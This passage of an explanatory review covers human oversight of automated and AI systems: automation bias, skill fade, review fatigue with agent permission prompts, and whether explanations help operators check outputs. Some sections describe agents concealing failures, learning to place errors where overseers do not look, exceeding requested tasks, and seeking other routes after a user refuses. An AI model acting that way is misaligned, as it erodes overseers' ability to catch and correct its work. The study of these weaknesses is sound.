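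Mental workload hardly changed when drivers supervised the car instead of driving it, which suggests that they don't look away just because they have capacity to spare. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers are trying to fend off boredom. Experience may matter too. In two of the studies, only drivers who already knew such systems did more side tasks when the car was driving itself.

A change in where drivers look can sometimes help them. In one simulator study, drivers with the automation on spent more time looking at cues to what the traffic ahead was about to do, which should help them anticipate trouble. Study design can also affect the results. When 30 people drove partly automated cars for six to eight weeks, they did fewer side tasks when they could choose when to use the automation than when the researchers told them which mode to use.

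None of this directly measures how well drivers take over, because Vasta and Biondi left out studies that looked only at takeovers. But a driver taking over must first look at the road, then work out what is wrong and decide what to do before braking or steering. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 63 metres during a two-second glance at a screen, before the driver has begun any of these steps. Bainbridge concluded that if a failure in an industrial plant develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that if nobody can make the response reliable enough, the process should not be built. Uber did the opposite with its car in Tempe, leaving emergency braking to the operator.

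With level 2 driving automation, a driver who is watching can see the same road as the car's cameras. The evidence from driving is therefore mostly about attention, and little of it shows what happens to skill.

### Whether skill fades

An operator can regain attention in a moment but needs practice to recover lost skill. Measuring the loss of skill requires testing operators without the automation after they have worked with it for some time, which few employers have reason to do.

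In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible polyps on the screen during the examination. After the tool arrived, doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the tool arrived with unaided examinations in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

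This is closer to the question than most of the laboratory work, because a doctor needs this ability to find a polyp the AI has missed. But it is an observational study comparing two periods, and other things besides the tool could have changed between them. The patients may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments did not capture. The centres also did more colonoscopies in total in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used the tool.

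Even if the tool caused the whole drop, the doctors might not have lost skill. They may have grown used to a machine that highlights polyps and searched less carefully without it, while still being able to recognise every polyp they looked at. That would be a problem of attention, and it might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work. Three months seems a short time for experts to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations. A study that followed the same doctors for longer, including a period after they stopped using the AI, could help separate the two explanations.

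The automated plants Bainbridge described could rely on former manual operators, but a trainee who has always had the AI may never learn to do the job without it. Comparing experts before and after they start using AI cannot detect this problem.

### Overseers of AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply a stronger version of the argument to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing an agent to keep it safe wears down the abilities that oversight depends on. Their position paper draws on existing research rather than a new experiment.

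An agent's user often has to get a task done and supervise the agent at the same time. Supervising means following the agent's plan, the tools it picks, and their inputs and outputs, all of which usually appear faster than anyone can read them. Users who cannot keep up start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. They also get less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, because the agent does both. When something then goes wrong, they lack both an up-to-date understanding of the work and the practice needed to recognise good work. Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators, but an agent's user has much more information to follow.

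Training AI systems on human approval can create a feedback loop that industrial automation did not have, since a chemical plant's controller did not change according to how closely its operator was watching. Developers often train language models on people's approval and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. A tired overseer approves more readily, especially if the agent's explanation reads well. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely still. An agent that could predict what its overseer tends not to check might even learn to put its failures there.

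Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a possibility, and some of its links have more support than others. They cite research showing that people prefer and trust models that agree with them, and that agents sometimes conceal failures. Showing that the whole loop occurs would require evidence that overseers' judgement got worse over time, that their poorer approvals went into training, and that the next agent was harder to oversee as a result. Developers could weaken the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the work was correct.

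They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. The first point is a good one for an agent that acts quickly and irreversibly, but weaker for one that drafts a report, which the user can still read and judge like a page of search results. The second fits the finding that updates to a system can make what an operator has learned about its errors misleading.

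They answer the objection that better-aligned agents will need less oversight by saying that it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. The conundrum is another reason to doubt the objection. If agents do become more reliable, their overseers will see fewer errors and get less practice at catching them, and a wrong action by an agent with more authority may do more damage.

The slogan conflates two activities that may have different effects. Having an agent write code takes away practice at writing it, but reviewing the agent's code carefully gives practice at reading code and finding faults, and an overseer who did this well might improve. Most of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite on lost skills concerns people who hand work over to AI, so it supports the first effect more than the second. The danger is greatest when overseers have stopped both doing the work and reviewing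 it properly, perhaps because they have too many requests to approve. Researchers could test how much each contributes by planting known errors in an agent's work over several months and comparing overseers who still do part of the job by hand with those who only approve.

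## Automation bias and review fatigue: why operators approve wrong outputs

An operator may have the skill, evidence and authority to reject a wrong output and still approve it. Researchers explain this with two ideas that are often conflated. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, including when the output is wrong. Complacency is reduced monitoring, and the NTSB found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. An inspector who opens a flagged photograph, sees only a shadow and still reports a crack shows automation bias, while one who has stopped opening the photographs is complacent.

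### Errors of omission and errors of commission

*Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, divides the mistakes that result from automation bias into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine failed to detect it, as when an operator leaves a cracked rail in service because a classifier did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when an operator slows trains over a sound rail because of a false flag.

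Complacency leads mainly to errors of omission. Errors of commission are harder to trace to a cause, because a person who follows bad advice may never have looked at the other evidence, or may have looked and given it too little weight. Displaying that evidence more prominently would help if the person hadn't looked at it, but perhaps not if they had underweighted it.

Skitka's group asked 80 students to fly eight short simulated flights. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

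Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so exaggerated faith in it does not explain these errors.

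Specialists can make such errors even with a tool they distrust. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe their study of experts reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with a program that marks suspicious areas. The program reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others, even among readers who said they did not trust it.

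Alberdi and colleagues suggest several ways that readers can make omissions without being lazy. Readers like to work out why the program marked a spot, so false marks take up time they need to search the rest of the image. A reader may also wait to see whether the program marks a borderline feature that would once have been enough to recall the patient. Alberdi and colleagues therefore distrust the word "complacency", because it blames the operator for what may be a fault in the tool. It also encourages managers to respond with more training, which does not reduce the false marks.

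### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when defects are rare. Suppose the railway photographs 10,000 segments of a well-kept line, of which 20 are defective. Its classifier catches 95% of defects and wrongly flags 2% of sound segments. It therefore flags 19 defective segments and about 200 sound ones, so only 8.7% of its 219 flags are correct. The one missed defect is among the 9,781 unflagged segments, which nobody looks at.

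The inspector spends most of the day rejecting flags, since about eleven in every twelve flagged pictures show undamaged track. A real crack that looks like the last ten shadows may then be rejected too. If the inspector wrongly rejects one real flag in ten, about two defects get through, twice as many as the classifier missed. This is the opposite of automation bias, because the inspector has stopped trusting the classifier's flags.

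Now suppose the supplier improves the classifier until it catches 99% of defects and wrongly flags only one sound segment in 5,000.

| | Original classifier | Improved classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | 219 | About 22 |
| Real defects among the flags | 19 (8.7%) | About 20 (91%) |
| False flags for the inspector to reject | About 200 | About 2 |
| Missed defects | 1 per inspection | 1 in every five inspections |
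| Time needed to find one missed defect, at 30 seconds a picture | About 82 hours | About 416 hours |

The improved classifier makes the railway much safer, but each review now seems more pointless, and inspectors who used to reject flags out of habit start confirming them out of habit. If an inspector confirmed all 22 flags without opening a picture, a repair crew would make two wasted trips, and a manager looking at the results might not notice any difference from careful work.

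Searching the unflagged pictures becomes almost impossible to justify. If the railway photographed the line every week, the classifier would miss a defect about every five weeks, and finding it would take one inspector more than ten working weeks. An inspector who searched would almost never find a defect, so they would get no feedback on whether the search was any good.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

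AI agents can stop to ask their users for permission many times an hour. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when these requests lead users to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The largest set of figures on operator approvals comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of prompts asking permission for a single action. This rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless.

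To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, while an automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

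The rate was also lower later in a session. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue is probably part of the reason, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who click through quickly also get through more prompts, so the later group may have included more people who were careless from the start.

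The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Some may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any damage, which would make them less careful than a developer with a live database at stake. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and people tend to take more care when they are being watched. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

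Anthropic also sells the product, and it published these results to explain why Claude Code would stop asking for permission by default, so a low score for human reviewers supported its case. But even if real developers were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands. In a post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asks for independent confirmation of other claims in the announcement but readily accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe.

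Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

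In 31 reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge. Permission prompts usually display a command, but users sometimes can't tell from it what will happen to their files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Even a fully alert user would have to open the file and read it to know what the command does. Missing information explains less in Anthropic's experiment, because the planted command was plainly dangerous.

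*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may keep approving an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and not necessarily because they trust it more. It also points to errors that careful answers to the prompts would not prevent. Several participants described agents that did more than they were asked to while staying inside the folders they had permission to use. When a user refuses a request, the agent is designed to look for another way to reach its goal, so refusing may only delay the result the user objected to.

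Claude Code users are far more critical of plans than of commands, rejecting 39% of the plans they are asked to approve. Some of those rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind, so the figure does not measure how many bad plans users catch. It does suggest that the same people who approve commands with little scrutiny will stop and read a description of the whole task, which is one reason to consider moving reviews from commands to plans.

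### Professionals given wrong advice

Professionals also follow wrong advice when they have few cases and plenty of time, so fatigue from constant prompts cannot be the full explanation. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about 12 minutes per case. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

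*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received error-free advice with physicians who received flawed advice. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

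The planted errors affected only half the cases, so if the sound advice worked equally well in both groups, the drop on the affected cases was about 28 points. The effect of reading bad advice may be larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only around 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much worse doctors perform with bad advice than they would unaided.

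Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing the answer of an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

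When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the cited sources did not support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought the sources did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Still, the pattern fits automation bias poorly if the term means blind deference, because these physicians looked at the evidence CORA had selected and misjudged it.

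Experience seems to protect people against automation bias, but to varying degrees. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

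*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, found that false AI marks had no effect on experts. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable when reading alone, but only 7 of 30 after the AI had marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 both times. The study had only nine readers, too few to show whether experts are immune to false marks or just less susceptible.

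Wrong advice can also change people's decisions without changing how they interpret the evidence. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images with misleading estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that the trainees had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. An audit that checked only their reading of the images would have missed these changes.

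Some professionals are more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague. Breast-screening programmes often have two people read each image, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined the effect of replacing the first reader with AI. After a wrong first reading, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI as if it came from a person. Even so, final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than without it (85.0%), and the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did.

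How advice is presented also matters. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Some also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The ratings gave them evidence from outside ChatGPT, though it was still machine-generated, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the accuracy figure.

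### When following the machine is rational

Experimenters studying automation bias plant far more errors than most working systems make. Outside the laboratory, operators who follow a system that is nearly always right will rarely be wrong, so calling their reliance on it a bias may be unfair.

Skitka's results give the objection some support. The students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the 12 where it was wrong. The gain was also larger than the loss in a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, in which correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, the AI would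 improve overall accuracy if it was right more than about 26% of the time.

The physicians who used CORA might have done better by deferring to it more. Unaided, they got 521 of 736 decisions right. Accepting all of CORA's answers would have corrected 171 of their errors and introduced 48 new ones, giving 521 + 171 − 48 = 644 correct answers, or 87.5%. By choosing case by case, they got 82.6% right. A physician who had no good way of telling CORA's right answers from its wrong ones would have done best on these questions by accepting them all.

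But a physician who always accepted CORA's answer would not have been checking anything. All of CORA's wrong answers would have gone through, including the 48 that the physicians had got right by themselves. Always deferring would have given 87.5% accuracy, while physicians who always knew which of the two answers to keep would have reached 692 correct answers, or 94.0%. Scrutiny could have added that difference, but an organisation that relies on its operators for scrutiny gets none of that improvement when they sensibly defer.

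Whether a particular check is worth making depends on four quantities. Checking pays when

chance that the output is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous, and a user who spends 20 seconds reading each command catches half of the dangerous ones. The user would have to read 2,000 commands, on average, to stop one, which would take about 11 hours. That is a very good use of time if the command could wipe out a company's customer database, but a poor one if the worst outcome is a lost scratch file. When the approval prompt gives no information about a command's effects, careful reading catches almost none of the dangerous ones, so it is reasonable for users to approve commands without reading them.

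This also gives a fairer test of complacency, which is whether operators look less often than they should, given that looking takes attention from other tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way for people in a flight simulation to divide their attention, and found that it did not depend on how reliable the automation was. In earlier experimental data, people with constantly reliable automation had departed from this optimum and did worse as a result. The finding depends on the costs the model assigns to each task, but it suggests that some complacency is a real mistake.

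Skitka's students had less excuse than most operators for following a usually correct machine, because they could check it at a glance against gauges they knew to be accurate. Other researchers have argued that operators rely on imperfect tools to save attention for other work, but these students gained nothing measurable by disregarding the gauges. Those with the aid did no better at the joystick task than those without it, and they found the session just as difficult.

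An operator's incentive to check outputs also depends on who bears the loss from a mistake. A developer who approves commands without reading them may lose their own files, and can decide how much risk to take. A caseworker who accepts every risk score saves the same few minutes, but the claimant is harmed when a score is wrong. Accepting every score can therefore be rational for the caseworker but bad policy for the agency, particularly if the agency sets a quota that leaves no time to open the file.

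## Interpretability for operators: when an explanation helps to check an output

Operators often approve wrong outputs because a proper check takes more time than it seems to be worth. Many developers have the system explain its outputs, hoping that operators will notice when the reasons are bad. Whether this works depends on who reads the explanation and how long they have. Interpretability for operators is the extent to which the person using an output can understand it well enough to judge it in the time available. An inspector with 30 seconds per photograph may be unable to judge the outputs of a model that a specialist could understand after a month of study.

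### Four kinds of information about a system

People who ask for an "explanation" of an AI system may want any of four things, which suit different readers.

| Kind of information | Railway example | Who can use it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model's workings | The classifier's weights and internal activity | Developers, and outside auditors if the supplier lets them in | Weeks or months |
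| An explanation of one output | The patch of the photograph that most influenced the flag | Developers looking for faults, and sometimes operators | Seconds to minutes |
| An account of reliability | The classifier finds 97% of cracks but often mistakes wet leaves for them | Developers, auditors and operators | Long to compile, seconds to apply |
| Evidence for checking the output | A clear photograph, or a crew's measurement of the rail | Operators, and auditors checking a sample | Seconds for a photograph, hours for a crew |

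The researchers who studied the pneumonia model could read its rules, which is how they found one that treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk of death. The Dutch civil servants who reviewed benefit claims could not see why the system had flagged a particular claim. Even with that explanation, they would still have needed the family's documents to find out whether the claim was fraudulent.

An explanation of where an AI is reliable can help operators decide which outputs to check. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning the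 AI's strengths and weaknesses and then looking for points it had awarded wrongly. The workshops only collected participants' experiences and wishes, so they don't show which approach catches more errors.

### The cost of checking an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the output. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) frames a similar idea as a trade-off between effort and benefit. A person who receives an AI's answer can redo the task, check the answer or accept it. If checking the answer takes as much effort as redoing the task, the explanation has made neither more attractive.

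The comparison is easy to calculate if a check always exposes a wrong answer and the person then does the task by hand. The average time per case is

time to check + (share of answers that are wrong × time to redo the task)

and checking beats redoing everything only when

time to check < share of answers that are right × time to redo the task

Suppose a person has to find which of four exits can be reached from the start of a large maze. Only one can, and solving the maze takes five minutes. An AI names the right exit 80% of the time. If it gives only the exit, the person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If it also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which might take 20 seconds. Checking the route first saves time on average if it takes less than 240 seconds (0.8 × 300). For ten mazes, the person would spend 200 seconds checking routes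 and 600 seconds solving the two mazes the AI got wrong, for a total of 800 seconds instead of the 3,000 needed to solve all ten.

A program that decides whether a film review is positive can highlight the words that influenced it most. In Fok and Weld's example, it highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words are positive, so the reader has to read the rest of the review to discover that the answer is wrong, and by then has done the whole task. In one experiment with product reviews, people took about 17 seconds per review and the AI was right 84% of the time, so a check would have had to take less than about 14 seconds to save time. A reader can check faster than that by skipping the text without highlights, but may then miss the sentence that shows the answer is wrong.

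Highlighting can work well when a single sentence is enough to settle the question. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trustworthy encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer at a glance. No single sentence settles whether a review is favourable overall, so the reader can't check that answer in the same way.

An explanation can make a positive output easy to check without making a negative one any easier. For example, a valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that goes through a wall does not prove that there is none. Similarly, a box drawn around a suspected crack shows a railway inspector where to look, but a classifier that finds no crack cannot mark a place to inspect. An explanation can therefore make false alarms easier to reject while leaving missed cracks as hard to find as before.

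Whether an explanation helps also depends on exactly what the operator needs to check. Suppose a maze has three usable exits and the AI recommends the nearest. Drawing a route to that exit does not show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only if the AI drew the shortest route to each of the three exits, though they have not tested this. A doctor faces the same difficulty when a program gives good reasons for one drug but does not mention the alternatives.

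Predictions about people are even harder to check, because the outcome depends partly on things that have not happened yet. A judge can check whether the facts behind a defendant's risk score are correct and whether the score uses a factor it shouldn't, but no explanation lets the judge verify that the defendant will commit a crime next year.

When answers are easy to check, even a poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who, working alone, classifies 80% of images correctly, and an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the AI's explanations always show whether it is right, the person can accept its correct answers and classify the remaining images unaided, for an overall accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

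### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Many researchers judge an explanation by its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes the process that produced the output. For judging a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability, meaning whether the explanation lets a person check the output. If an operator can see that a route drawn by an AI reaches the destination, the route is worth following however the AI found it. A complete list of a large model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't help the operator check the output in the time available.

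They accept that faithful explanations have other uses. Developers can use them to find faults, auditors can check whether a model relies on a forbidden factor, and operators may gradually learn what a system is good at. Occasionally an explanation also exposes an error in a single case. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But it may still be correct, so the doctor has to examine the scan anyway.

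Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 21, people with an explained AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, people with an explained AI outperformed both, and Fok and Weld judged these to be the only comparisons in which the explanation let people verify the answer. This pattern fits their theory closely, but they classified the explanations themselves after the outcomes had been published. An experiment that varies how much effort checking takes is a better test.

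Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people in total, using mazes and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The first compared 340 people, half of whom saw the AI's route as well as its chosen exit. In mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes 50 squares wide, those who saw the route accepted wrong exits less often.

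The form of the explanation also mattered. Other participants got the same route in written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace on the maze themselves. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

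These results are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes, and that overreliance is not simply a fixed habit. They are weaker evidence about real AI systems, because the researchers drew every wrong route through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the error. A wrong medical diagnosis or fraud score seldom contains such an obvious error.

### Explanations that persuade people

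In many early studies, people with an AI that explained its outputs did better than people working alone. The explanations may not have caused the improvement, because the AI was usually much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. People could have improved that much by agreeing with the AI more often, without understanding its explanations.

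Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. (Fok and Weld were both on the team.) They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer reviews, book reviews or questions from a law school entrance test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was usually highlighted phrases for the reviews, and it was a short argument written by a person for the law questions.

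On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%. Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant change. In the other two tasks, explanations also did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

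Explanations may persuade partly because of the order in which people receive information. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* describes how people anchor on a system's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, which can turn into a search for confirmation. An explanation supplies the first piece of confirming information. In the beer-review study, researchers tried to counter this by also highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, since doubting the AI is little help to someone who cannot work out the right answer.

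*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

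It did matter who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people alone recognised 81% of birds and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone judged 55% correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation is a poor substitute for an operator's own skill, and automation that reduces that skill will also make explanations less useful.

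Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis in which AI agents search for new studies and extract the results. As of October 2026, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. The pattern was much the same. People with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

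Explanations look more promising in the new data, where studies that provided them found larger gains over people working alone. These gains do not show that people caught more of the AI's errors, because explanations can also produce gains by persuading people to agree with an AI that is usually correct. The link is also exploratory. Studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and the researchers tested many possible links without correcting for the number of tests. They conclude that controlled experiments are needed.

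### Putting the evidence on the screen

Two experiments from 2026 compare explanations with the evidence an operator would need to check an output independently. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

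| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements overall | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated from the two rows above) | About 74% | About 81% | About 41% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with the explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers. Their accuracy stayed comparable because most of the answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. People who saw the three paragraphs caught the most errors, but they also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with about 9% for those with the full article. A manager looking only at overall accuracy would not see these differences and might choose the explanation because it is fastest.

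The experiment was a particularly hard test of AI explanations because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes objected to a wrong answer. A model told to look for errors might have helped more, but the result is a reason for caution about tools that justify whatever answer they are given.

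Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with an AI explanation. Short extracts may also omit something the summary should have included, so an operator checking a long report sometimes needs the whole source.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Everyone could click to open two source documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw no explanation, only the verdict and a confidence figure.

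People used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. Explanations therefore did not noticeably increase overreliance in this study, probably because participants could compare them with the documents. Some participants reported that an explanation had helped them spot a fault in the AI's logic. But participants also opened fewer documents when they had an explanation. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% in the group without.

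Easy access to the documents seems to have made people much more likely to open them. Only three of the 208 participants never opened one, whereas people in earlier studies followed links to outside websites between 10% and 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues had also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. In ordinary work, an operator may have to judge the source as well, and some participants said they found it hard to trust evidence without knowing where it came from.

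Another kind of display shows operators what the automation is doing, which engineers call automation transparency. In a power plant, for example, a screen might show which valve an automatic controller is moving and its target pressure. *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) found that such displays can improve the performance of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator.

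This is consistent with the disappointing results from online workers, because a licensed operator knows how the plant should respond and can compare the display with separate instruments. If the display shows the controller opening a valve but the flow doesn't change, the operator can spot the discrepancy without knowing how the controller makes decisions.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

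Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which sometimes gives the operator something to check. In a long calculation, for example, a reader can verify each step, and in some fields of mathematics a computer can do so. But reading a fluent argument does not always help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning helps people check its answers. Nineteen students who had passed a placement test judged answers to competition mathematics problems, some shown with the reasoning and some without. They judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The study and the difference were both small, but the results show no sign that the reasoning helped.

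For a larger comparison, they defined a score called balanced verifiability. It is the average of a reader's accuracy on four groups of answers:

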